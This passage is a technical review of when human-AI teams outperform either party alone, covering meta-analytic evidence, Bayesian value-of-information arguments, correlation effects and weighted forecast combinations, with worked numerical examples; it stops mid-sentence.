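# Human-AI complementarity with biased humans, suboptimal decision rules and limited data

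## What a human-AI complementarity result claims

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system together decide or predict better than either does alone. It could arise when a radiologist reads a scan with the help of a classifier, or when a planner adjusts a statistical sales forecast. If the pair does no better than its stronger member, an organisation that cares only about accuracy could use that member and save the cost of the other. Theorists have proved that under stated conditions a combination can outperform both parties, and sometimes that it must. Experimenters mostly find that the combination does not outperform both. Whether these findings conflict depends on what the theorems cover.

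### Terms and a running example

Suppose a human forecaster and an AI model both predict tomorrow's highest temperature. Y is the actual temperature, H is the forecaster's prediction and A is the model's. The loss of a prediction measures how bad it was. Here it is the squared error, so a forecast three degrees off has a loss of 9. For yes-or-no questions, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Expected loss is the average loss over the whole population of cases, which for yes-or-no questions is the error rate.

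A combining rule is any procedure, in a formula or in a person's head, that turns H and A into one prediction. Some rules blend the two figures, for example 0.7H + 0.3A. Others hand each case entirely to the human or entirely to the AI, a design known as deferral. Let h be the expected loss of the human alone, a that of the AI alone, and t that of the two together under some rule. Then

- augmentation means t < h;
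- complementarity means t < min(h, a).

Augmentation and complementarity differ only when the AI alone outperforms the human alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "synergy" and notes that augmentation is a sensible standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those with their usual resources scored 75% on diagnostic cases, while those who worked with a language model scored 82% or 85%, depending on who gave an opinion first. The model alone scored 90%. The trial therefore showed augmentation but no sign of complementarity, although the difference between the assisted clinicians and the model alone was not statistically significant.

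"The better party" can mean the party with the lower average loss or the party with the lower loss on each case. Suppose the human's losses on two cases are 0 and 4, the AI's are 4 and 0, and the team's are 1 and 1. The team averages 1 and each party averages 2, so the team wins on average, but on each case one party had a better answer than the team. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argues for the stricter case-by-case standard in medicine and other work where single errors matter. He proves that no deferral design can meet this standard, because the output is always one of the two available answers and its loss cannot be lower than the smaller of their losses. Most of the literature compares averages, and this report uses "complementarity" in that sense.

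Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) stress in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that nobody can compute complementarity at the moment of decision, because the calculation needs the true outcomes. They add that it is a relative measure. Two poor predictors can therefore achieve it and still perform poorly together.

Which rule does best depends on the joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of every combination of human judgment, AI output and true outcome. The rule with the lowest expected loss, given the true joint distribution, is the optimal rule. Separate accuracy records for the human and the AI do not determine it, since they leave open whether the two go wrong on the same occasions. For numerical forecasts the error correlation, the correlation between H − Y and A − Y, captures this. At 0, knowing one party's error is no help in predicting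 the other's with a straight-line formula; at 1, the errors rise and fall in exact proportion. (For right-or-wrong answers the term refers to the tendency to be wrong on the same cases.)

Many theorems also assume that probability forecasts are calibrated, meaning that of the cases given probability p, a share p turn out true. A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. For example, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

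In the running example, the forecaster's and the model's errors both have mean zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. Expected squared error therefore equals the variance, which gives a loss of h = 1 for the forecaster and a = 1.44 for the model. The correlation between their errors is either 0.5 or 0.8. A linear prediction of one party's errors from the other's explains 25% of the variance at a correlation of 0.5 and 64% at 0.8. Because the forecaster is more accurate than the model, augmentation and complementarity coincide, and both require a combination with a loss below 1.

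### Three claims of different strength

"Humans and AI are complementary on this task" can stand for any of three statements.

1. A possibility claim: for this joint distribution, some combining rule beats both parties.
2. A claim about a named rule: for this joint distribution, the plain average (or the doctor's final call after seeing the AI's answer) beats both parties.
3. A guarantee: the named rule beats both parties for every joint distribution in a stated class.

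The optimal combining rule can never do worse than the better party, because ignoring the AI and ignoring the human are both combining rules. A possibility claim therefore needs an argument only for a strict gain, and it does not establish that any particular rule achieves one. Suppose the forecaster with error standard deviation 1 is now paired with a much worse model, with error standard deviation 3, and that both are unbiased with uncorrelated errors. Their expected losses alone are 1 and 9. The rule 0.9H + 0.1A has expected loss 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.90, which is below both, so the possibility claim is true. The plain average has expected loss 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.50, so the claim is false for averaging, and the forecaster would do far better to ignore this model than to average with it.

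The plain average is guaranteed to beat both parties over a narrower class of cases, those in which both forecasts are unbiased, their errors are uncorrelated, and the larger standard deviation is less than √3 (about 1.73) times the smaller. To rely on this guarantee, a user needs to know only that the case falls within the class, not the exact standard deviations. But the class may exclude the user's case. It excludes the model with standard deviation 3, and also the running example, whose errors are correlated.

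Impossibility results should be read the same way. Ferrario describes a framework by Donahue and colleagues for yes-or-no classification, which divides cases into types and assumes that within each type the combined loss lies somewhere between the human's loss and the AI's. Under that assumption, complementarity cannot occur if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case. In the temperature example there is only one type of case and the forecaster is better on it, yet the 90/10 blend has a loss of 0.90, below the range from 1 to 9. This doesn't contradict the result, because blending two numbers lets their errors partly cancel, and the framework assumes that such cancellation never brings the combined loss below both individual losses.

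### The premises

Theorems in this field commonly lean on some or all of five premises, which are easiest to see in the running example.

- Someone knows the joint distribution. The designer of the rule has the figures 1, 1.2 and 0.5 (or 0.8) in hand, and knows that both parties' errors average zero.
- The rule in use is the optimal one. Nobody settles for half-and-half out of convenience, and nobody weighs the two forecasts by feel.
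- The data suffice to learn the rule. In practice the figures come from past cases with a record of the forecaster's number, the model's number and the outcome, and a few dozen such cases leave a correlation quite uncertain.
- The human's judgment is sound. The forecaster draws the right conclusion from what he or she knows, and is not, for instance, two degrees too warm every winter.
- The human's judgment stays the same when advice arrives. The number that enters the rule is the number the forecaster would have given without seeing the model's.

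The first three concern the rule and whether anyone can find and apply it. A possibility claim does not need them, because it can be true of the joint distribution even if nobody knows that distribution. The other two concern the rule's inputs. If the forecaster moves towards the model's figure after seeing it, their errors become more correlated, and a weight computed from a correlation of 0.5 is no longer the right one.

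### What the experiments have found

The most cited evidence is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The combination did better than the human alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

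| Comparison with the better party | Pooled g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among given options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The figure for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and does not differ reliably from zero, though it does differ reliably from the figure for decision tasks. The difference between cases where people outperform the AI and cases where the AI outperforms people is much clearer. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks from a single study that used the same interface for both. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on each task. On bird images, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On spotting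 fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues conjecture that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. This is plausible because a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the sample, but the meta-analysis does not test it.

Results vary widely, and an estimated 98% of the variation reflects something other than sampling error. The average result therefore does not describe any particular workplace, and an average over participants may not describe any one participant. The measured g is also biased slightly downward, especially in small experiments, because the better of two measured scores tends to overstate the better party's true performance.

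The studies end in mid-2023, before most of today's language models existed. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, with data up to 26 October 2026 and almost no overlap with the earlier set. They report augmentation of g = 0.53 and, against the better party, g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). These results give little support to the idea that the shortfall was fading, which the 2022–23 studies might suggest. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the average effect among those studies alone was no longer distinguishable from zero.

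The second number calls for some caution because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. These limitations don't change the sign of the result, but they make its size less certain. Health care shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance but teams beat both baselines less often than expected.

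### Why an average shortfall does not refute a theorem

A possibility claim is about the best available rule. The experiments measured a different one, namely whatever participants did with the advice on the screen. Let o be the expected loss of the optimal rule. Then the shortfall splits into two parts:

t − min(h, a) = (t − o) − (min(h, a) − o)

The first bracket is the behavioural penalty, the loss from using the AI's output differently from the optimal rule. The second is the available gain, the improvement the optimal rule would have made over the better party, and it is never negative. A shortfall means that the penalty exceeded the available gain, which could have been zero or large. In the hotel-review task, always following the AI would have given 73% accuracy, so the optimal rule would have reached at least that. Leaving sampling error aside, people's handling of the advice therefore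 lowered accuracy by at least four percentage points. The three accuracy figures are not enough to work out how much more than 73% was possible.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, draw a related distinction between complementarity potential and the complementarity effect a team achieves. In their worked example of 25 cases, the AI errs on 13 and the human on 15, including 5 on which both err. Picking the right party every time would leave 5 errors. Their hypothetical team makes 9, an effect of 4 compared with the AI alone. Had it made 14, a meta-analysis would have recorded a loss, even though the human could still have corrected the AI on 8 cases. However, even the optimal rule for combining the two answers may make well over 5 errors, because it must be applied without knowing the outcome. It can pick the right party every time only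 if the available information, such as each party's confidence, reveals who is right.

The experiments do count against stronger claims. One well-measured failure refutes a guarantee of complementarity if the guarantee covers that case, and the pooled results make it unlikely that showing people AI advice generally produces complementarity. But the pooled results depend on which study designs were included. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials without practice, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Studies with feedback after each case showed tentatively better results (g = 0.12 against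 −0.17 without it, neither credibly different from zero), but no study varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes.

To test a possibility claim directly, researchers would record the human's judgment before showing any advice, use some of the cases to fit a rule that combines the human and AI judgments, and score the rule on the rest. Berger and colleagues describe synergy as well documented when researchers statistically combine independent judgments in this way.

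## The optimal rule with known probabilities

The theory of the optimal rule assumes that the user knows the joint distribution of the human judgment, the AI judgment and the truth, and always makes the best decision it allows. A statistician who combines recorded judgments after the fact can approach this by estimating how both relate to the truth and applying whatever formula works best, but a doctor with a recommendation on the screen usually can do neither. Under these assumptions, a second source of information never does harm, and a short argument shows when it helps.

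### Why a further signal cannot hurt an optimal user

Let H now stand for everything the human knows about a case, and A for the AI's output. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure a source of information by how far it could lower expected loss. Call L₀ the expected loss of the best fixed decision, the one a user would make every time with nothing to go on. The value of a signal S is then

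v(S) = L₀ − (lowest expected loss of any rule based on S),

and the marginal value of the AI given the human is

v(A|H) = v(H, A) − v(H),

where v(H, A) is the value of seeing both signals. Because a user who sees both can still ignore either one, the lowest loss with both signals is never above the lowest loss with one. Neither v(A|H) nor v(H|A), the marginal value of the human given the AI, can therefore be negative.

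Complementarity requires the pair to have a strictly lower loss than either party alone. Suppose each party alone uses its own signal optimally, so that the human's loss is h = L₀ − v(H) and the AI's is a = L₀ − v(A). The optimal rule for both signals has loss o = L₀ − v(H, A), so h − o = v(A|H) and a − o = v(H|A). The pair can therefore outperform the human exactly when v(A|H) > 0, and the AI exactly when v(H|A) > 0. Complementarity is possible exactly when both values are positive, whereas augmentation requires only v(A|H) > 0.

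If the AI already has all the human's information and some more, then v(H|A) = 0, and the best the pair can do is match the AI. Amin and colleagues' claim that an optimal user always achieves complementarity is therefore slightly too strong.

Whether A has positive marginal value depends on the loss. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of Y given what the user knows, and v(A|H) is the mean squared change in that prediction when the user learns A, so any change gives A value. If the user must pick from a few options, A has value only where it changes the best pick.

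For squared error, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows how to use an AI's forecast to improve on a human's. A linear formula predicts the AI's forecast from the human's, and the residual is the AI's forecast minus that prediction. If the residual correlates with the truth, adding a suitable multiple of it to the human's forecast lowers the expected loss. Choosing the multiple requires knowing the sign and size of that correlation, and a user who is uncertain about the AI's quality may know neither.

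In the running example, suppose the errors are normally distributed and the two forecasts are the only information about tomorrow's temperature. At an error correlation of 0.5, the optimal rule is about 0.68H + 0.32A, and the loss falls from the forecaster's 1 to 0.871, so the marginal value v(A|H) is 0.129. At a correlation of 0.8, the model is just as accurate, but the optimal rule is about 0.92H + 0.08A and the loss is 0.997, so v(A|H) is only 0.003.

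### Two weak flags for a rare disease

Amin and colleagues give an example of the opposite extreme, in which two signals are far more informative together than apart. A disease affects 0.1% of a population. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. They draw on different evidence, so their flags are independent among the sick and among the healthy.

Out of 100,000 people, 100 are sick and 99,900 are healthy. The doctor flags 70 of the sick and 999 of the healthy, so a person with the doctor's flag is sick with probability 70/1,069, or 6.5%. The same holds for the AI's flag. Of the people the doctor flags, the AI also flags 49 of the sick (70% of 70) and about 10 of the healthy (1% of 999), so a person with both flags is sick with probability 49/59, or 83.1%.

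Suppose that missing a sick person and treating a healthy one each count as a loss of one unit. Treatment is then the better choice when the probability of disease is above 50%. Neither party's flag alone raises the probability that high, so the best decision with either signal is to treat nobody, as with no signal, and v(H) = v(A) = 0. With both signals, doctors treat the people with two flags, and the loss per 100,000 people drops from 100 units (all missed patients) to 61 (51 missed patients and 10 needless treatments). The AI's marginal value is therefore 39 units per 100,000 people, even though v(A) = 0.

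The result depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If the treatment were so dangerous that doctors treated only above a 90% probability, two flags would not change any decision and the marginal value would be zero.

The gain is just as sensitive to the independence of the two flags. Suppose the AI flags 20% of the healthy people whom the doctor flags, perhaps because a harmless condition misleads both. Each party's false positive rate can still be 1%, but about 200 healthy people now carry two flags. The probability of disease after two flags is then about 20%, which is below the 50% threshold, so the gain disappears.

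Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio v(A|H)/v(A) can take any value from zero upwards. The ratio is near zero if the AI mainly summarises an X-ray that the expert has already read well. Improving an AI's benchmark score raises v(A), but the expert gains little if the improvement comes from evidence the expert already uses. Even a large v(A|H) does not guarantee that a real user benefits, because the realised gain is v(A|H) minus the behavioural penalty.

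Researchers can estimate marginal values from records. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the human's decisions alone and another that also uses the AI's predictions. They use each model to choose the best action in every case and compare the average payoffs. Swapping the roles of human and AI gives the value that the human's decisions add to the AI's predictions. The baseline is the human's recorded decision, and a yes or no doesn't show how sure the person was, so the estimate can differ from what the AI would add to everything the person knows. The measure had some predictive power in their crowdsourced experiment, where participants improved more over their unaided performance when they worked with an AI that had more complementary information.

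### Confidence, correlation and the choice of a partner

The flags in the disease example don't include a level of confidence. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) models the case where a person and an image classifier each label a picture and give a level of confidence.

In the model, the human and the machine each have a hidden score for every possible label. Scores vary at random from picture to picture, but the correct label's score is higher on average than the wrong labels' scores. The gap between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, is called the separation d. A human or machine with a large d rarely confuses the right label with a wrong one. The human's and machine's scores for the same label come from a joint normal distribution. Its correlation r reflects how much the two tend to do well on the same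 pictures or favor the same wrong labels.

The model converts the machine's scores into a confidence for each label, which researchers can observe. People cannot reasonably give sixteen confidences per picture, so the human's scores and confidences stay hidden. The person picks a label, usually the one with the highest confidence but with some randomness, and rates the choice as low, medium or high confidence. Steyvers and colleagues fitted the model to pictures with known labels, then used it to compute the probability of each label for new pictures from the human's choice and rating and the machine's confidences.

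For an idealised version of this model, they showed that the accuracy of any pair depends on a single number, the pair's combined separation s. Accuracy is the chance that the correct label's combined score beats the scores of all the wrong labels, and it rises with s. For a human and an AI,

s² = (d_H² + d_A² − 2r·d_H·d_A) / (1 − r²).

For two equally good parties this simplifies to s = d√(2/(1 + r)).

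Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a human-AI pair is more accurate than two humans and also more accurate than two machines. For an organisation that will pay for two opinions in any case, this is a more relevant comparison than one with a single human and a single AI. If people and machines are equally accurate, the simplified formula shows that the mixed pair is complementary in this sense when the correlation between its members is lower than that between two humans and lower than that between two machines.

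When accuracies differ, a weaker partner is the better choice only if its lower correlation makes up for its lower accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues plotted the region of predicted success using correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two humans and 0.71 for two machines. With these values, the formulas imply that if the machine is stronger, the human's separation must be at least 72% of the machine's, or a second machine would be the better partner. If the human is stronger, the machine's separation must be at least 79% of the human's, or a second human would be.

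The test used a dataset now known as ImageNet-16H. It contains 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. Each photograph appears at four levels of added noise, for a total of 4,800 images. The 145 participants made 28,997 classifications, at least six for each image. The machine classifiers were five convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier at the time, each with four amounts of extra training on noisy images.

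The estimated correlations were about 0.4 for mixed pairs, 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks, so people and networks tended to find different images hard. Across 320 comparisons on images held out from fitting, mixed pairs were the most accurate when the person and the network had similar accuracy, a range that Steyvers and colleagues call relatively narrow. A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, was not always as accurate as two people.

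The dataset also shows how much confidence ratings contribute to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues gave the combining rule different amounts of information and averaged the accuracy of human–machine pairs over the five networks. The error model in the last row corrects for the categories that the human and the network each tend to confuse.

| Information used besides the chosen labels | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise |
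|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Both confidences | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Both confidences and the error model | 93.3% | 74.8% |

On the noisiest pictures, asking people for a three-level rating, which takes one extra click, added five percentage points when the machine's confidence was unavailable and 1.5 when it was available.

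This is good evidence that a statistical rule can take advantage of differences between people and machines, but little evidence of how people would have used the networks' advice, because a formula combined the judgments. The networks are also old, but the same two conditions have been found with language models. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, people and language models had to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience study from an altered version. The language models were slightly more accurate. Both were right more often when they were more confident, and they made errors on different items, which the paper treats as the conditions for effective teaming.

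### Is there a correlation above which no rule helps?

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make a stronger claim about correlation. They consider yes-or-no questions on which the human and the AI each give an answer and a confidence. They measure error correlation by whether each answer is right or wrong. Their theorem states that complementarity is achievable if and only if this correlation is below a threshold ρ*. They conclude that no rule based on answers and confidences can help when the correlation is at or above ρ*. They also suggest that most human-AI pairs exceed the threshold, which would explain why experiments so rarely find complementarity.

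Guo, Wu and Yiu use the threshold in a way that does not fit its formula. When both parties have accuracy p, the formula reduces to ρ* = p²/(1 − p), which gives 0.64/0.2 = 3.2 at 80% accuracy. No correlation exceeds 1, so a threshold of 3.2 rules out nothing. Yet they give the threshold at 80% accuracy as 0.8, using the approximation ρ* ≈ p. That approximation agrees with the formula only at p = 0.5, where both parties are guessing, and above about 62% accuracy the formula gives a threshold greater than 1. In a footnote, they restrict the formula to parties near chance and say that the threshold for more accurate parties depends on other quantities. The 80% illustration and a worked example with radiologists who are right 75% of the time both fall outside that restriction.

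A more basic problem is that the impossibility theorem puts every rule's accuracy strictly below the better party's once the correlation exceeds ρ*. Always following the better party is itself a rule, as the theorem also states, and it matches that party's accuracy exactly. The proof sketch also doesn't support a threshold below 1 when the parties are equally accurate. It places the threshold where the best rule, when the parties disagree, picks the right one no more often than always following the more accurate party would. With equally accurate parties, always following one of them is right in half of the disagreements, and the sketch shows the best rule's success rate approaching one half only as the correlation approaches 1.

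We can solve the equal-accuracy case by direct calculation. Suppose each party receives a normally distributed signal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of d/2 when the true answer is yes and −d/2 when it is no. Yes and no are equally common. Each party answers yes if its signal is positive, and its confidence grows with the signal's distance from zero. The two signals have correlation r given the true answer.

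A combining rule that used only the answers would give no gain at any correlation, because when the parties agree there is nothing to decide, and when they disagree each is equally likely to be right. Any gain has to come from the confidences. The natural rule is to follow the more confident party. This gives the same answer as adding the two signals and taking the sign of the total, since the larger signal determines the sign. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011) describes a more general version for groups, in which members weight each signal by its reliability and then add them.

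The sum has mean d or −d and variance 2 + 2r. The distance between its two means, measured in standard deviations, is

2d / √(2 + 2r) = d√(2/(1 + r)).

Steyvers and colleagues found this factor for equally good parties. The idea predates AI advice. Sorkin and Dai (1994, *Signal Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*) analysed how well a group could do if it combined its members' signals perfectly. The factor is above 1 for every r below 1, so following the more confident party then always yields some gain. For two parties who are each right 75% of the time, the results are as follows.

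| Signal correlation r | Correlation of right-or-wrong errors | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 76.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 75.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 75.1% |

The second column matters because Guo, Wu and Yiu's threshold applies to the correlation between errors, which is lower than the correlation between the underlying signals. At r = 0.95, the error correlation is 0.79. Their approximation implies that two parties with 75% accuracy cannot improve once their error correlation reaches 0.75, but the pair still gains about 0.3 percentage points. Guo, Wu and Yiu also judge that no confidence-based combination of their two radiologists, whose error correlation is 0.80, is likely to improve on either one. In this model, following the more confident radiologist gives 75.2% accuracy.

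High correlation therefore makes gains small but not impossible. Guo, Wu and Yiu's measurements are compatible with this. The mean gain was 4.2 percentage points among the 2,153 human-AI pairs below their threshold and 0.3 points (95% interval −0.2 to 0.8) among the 1,847 pairs at or above it. The interval is as consistent with a gain of half a point as with none, although they read the second figure as confirming that gains are impossible. The 0.3 does not confirm the calculation above either, because their pairs labelled images in 16 categories and were not equally accurate. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) provides separate evidence from machine classifiers that a rule that models the correlation can outperform the individual classifiers even when they are highly correlated.

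A weaker version of Guo, Wu and Yiu's explanation for the disappointing experiments is still plausible. If in most pairs the human and the AI are highly correlated, the available gain is a fraction of a percentage point, and small mistakes in using the advice can erase it.

Parties of unequal accuracy are a different matter, because for them the gain can vanish at a correlation below 1. The general formula for the pair's separation can be rewritten as

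s² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²),

where d₁ belongs to the stronger party and d₂ to the weaker. The second term is the improvement over the stronger party alone. It is zero only when r equals d₂/d₁, and it is positive on both sides of that value. So there is one correlation at which the weaker party adds nothing, and beyond it the gain returns.

Numerical forecasts follow the same pattern. In the running example the critical error correlation is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, which is why the gain at 0.8 was almost nil. At 0.9 the optimal rule is about 1.29H − 0.29A, and its loss is 0.977, lower than at 0.8. The model's weight is negative because, at such a high correlation, the gap between the two forecasts indicates part of the error they share, and the rule subtracts it. Few people would think to improve their own forecast by moving it away from the model's, and the rule also requires knowing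 the correlation accurately. If the correlation is really 0.8, the same weights give a loss of 1.07, which is worse than ignoring the model.

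## Fixed weights and other suboptimal rules

A combining rule can outperform both the human and the AI without being optimal. Few users know the optimal rule, so it matters how far a rule can depart from it before complementarity disappears. When the rule is a weighted average of two forecasts, the weights that preserve complementarity form an interval that can be calculated exactly. For yes-or-no decisions, complementarity depends on how the rule settles disagreements.

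### The tolerance interval for weights

Suppose the team's forecast is (1 − w)H + wA, where w is the weight on the AI. Write e_H = H − Y and e_A = A − Y for the two errors. The team's error is then e_H + w(e_A − e_H), the human's error plus a share w of the difference between the errors. If both forecasts are unbiased, the expected squared error is the variance of this sum,

L(w) = h − 2w(h − c) + w²D,

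where c is the covariance of the two errors and D = h + a − 2c is the variance of their difference. Completing the square gives

L(w) = o + D(w − w*)², with w* = (h − c)/D and o = h − D·w*².

Here o is the lowest loss any weighted average can achieve, and w* is the weight that achieves it. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this optimal weight to Bates and Granger, who derived it for pairs of forecasts in 1969. The term D(w − w*)² is the behavioural penalty for a user who blends the forecasts with a weight other than w*.

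A weight of 0 means using the human alone, and a weight of 1 means using the AI alone. Because L(w) depends only on the distance from w*, a weight beats the human if it is closer to w* than 0 is, and beats the AI if it is closer to w* than 1 is. When w* lies between 0 and 1, the average therefore beats both parties exactly when

max(0, 2w* − 1) < w < min(1, 2w*).

This tolerance interval is centred on w*. Every weight strictly between 0 and 1 works if w* is 0.5, but only weights between 0 and 0.2 work if w* is 0.1. Equal weights work when w* is between 0.25 and 0.75.

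In the running example, the forecaster's loss alone is 1 and the model's is 1.44.

| | Error correlation 0.5 | Error correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference, D | 1.24 | 0.52 |
| Best weight on the model, w* | 0.32 | 0.077 |
| Loss at the best weight | 0.871 | 0.997 |
| Weights that beat both parties | 0 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Loss at equal weights | 0.91 | 1.09 |

At a correlation of 0.5, equal weights are far from optimal but still achieve 70% of the possible reduction in loss (0.09 out of 0.129). At 0.8, their loss is 9% higher than the forecaster's own. A forecaster who does not know which correlation applies could give the model a weight of 0.1, which would reduce the loss in both cases, to 0.932 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.997 at 0.8.

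If the weaker party's errors have a standard deviation k times the stronger party's, and the correlation between their errors is r, an equal-weight average beats both parties when k² + 2rk < 3. With uncorrelated errors, k must be below 1.73, as stated earlier. The limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.11 at 0.8. The model in the running example has k = 1.2, so the average no longer beats both parties once the correlation reaches 0.65.

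When w* is zero or negative, no positive weight beats both parties. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that both optimal weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. In the running example, this ratio is 0.83, the critical value already found. At a correlation of 0.9, the weights that beat both parties lie between −0.57 and 0. The paper's formulas also show that estimating the weight from past data adds a further loss.

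The true value Y cancels out of the difference between the errors, so D is the variance of the disagreement between the two forecasts. Ferrario derives the same parabola for any recorded set of cases, with the average squared disagreement in place of D, and his version does not require unbiased forecasts. A planner can therefore work out from the forecasts alone how quickly the loss rises as the weight moves away from the best one, but needs outcomes to find the best weight.

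### Blends of AI forecasts and market prices

Prediction markets pool many traders' judgments into a price that can be read as a probability. Several researchers have blended these prices with AI forecasts and scored the result with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast (lower is better). *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, reports blends with fixed weights. On the final forecasts for each question, the market scored 0.176 and the average of four language models scored 0.219. Equal weights gave 0.189. A weight of 0.2 on the models, taken from earlier work in which a blend had beaten both sources, gave 0.179.

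Both blends scored worse than the market, and the parabola shows that no other positive weight would have beaten it. The scores at weights 0, 0.5 and 1 determine the curve, which has its minimum at a weight of about −0.13. At a weight of 0.2 it predicts 0.179, which matches the reported score. For *ForecastGym*'s scores on forecasts from all stages of each question, the same calculation puts the best weight close to zero. The weight of 0.2 suited other forecasts and other questions, but a weight that works for one set won't necessarily work for another.

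*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found that blending the AI's forecasts with a market's improved on both for one benchmark but not for another. The system's developers fitted the weights by regression and scored each question with weights fitted to the other questions. On the first benchmark, the market was more accurate than the AI, the AI's weight was about a third, and the blend beat both. On the second, the AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097 (lower is better). The AI's weight was 0.87, and the blend scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. The best weight for those questions, chosen in hindsight, could not have done worse than the AI, so this small shortfall came from having to estimate the weight.

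Simple averaging is risky when the partners differ in skill, even if their forecasts are rankings. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), human experts and 20 language models ranked new ventures by expected performance. Combining the best human with the best model gave a ranking that correlated 0.67 with the actual outcomes, lower than the best model alone. Every other ensemble tested also did worse than that model, including all the models together and all the humans together. The squared-error formula does not apply to rank correlations, but the result matches what it would predict for a strong forecaster averaged with a much weaker one. A rule that gave the weaker forecaster a small weight might have done better.

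### Combining losses and combining predictions

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) proves that a rule with a constant weight can never achieve complementarity. In the running example, however, a constant weight of one half achieved it at a correlation of 0.5. The two results are compatible because their weights apply to different things.

As mentioned earlier, Donahue and colleagues divide cases into types, which they call regimes. In regime i the human has an average loss h_i and the AI an average loss a_i. A combining function takes these two losses and returns the loss of the team. They make two assumptions about it:

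1. The team's loss in a regime depends only on the human's loss and the AI's loss there.
2. The team's loss in a regime is never below the smaller of the two losses or above the larger.

The team's loss in each regime is a weighted average of the human's loss and the AI's, and the weight on the human, w_i, may differ between regimes. In one illustration, doctors and an AI grade the severity of a disease from patient records of two equally common types. The doctors' average loss is 0.75 and the AI's is 0.50. The team puts a weight of 0.25 on the doctors for the first type and 0.75 for the second.

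| | Doctors | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller differences: type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Smaller differences: type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Smaller differences: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Larger differences: type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Larger differences: type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Larger differences: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The weights are the same in both halves of the table, but only the second half shows complementarity. With a constant weight of 0.5, the team's average loss would be 0.625 in both halves, halfway between 0.75 and 0.50. Any other constant weight would also give a loss between the two averages, which proves the theorem about constant weights.

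Donahue and colleagues prove the same for every convex combining function. A function is convex if its value at an average of several points is never above the average of its values at those points. The team's average loss over the regimes is therefore at least the function's value at the two parties' average losses, which by the second assumption is no smaller than the better party's average loss. The larger of the two losses is a convex function of them, but the smaller is not. A team that incurs only the smaller loss in every regime achieves complementarity whenever each party is better in some regime.

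What a team needs is a weight that moves in the right direction. If the AI is better on average, the exact condition is

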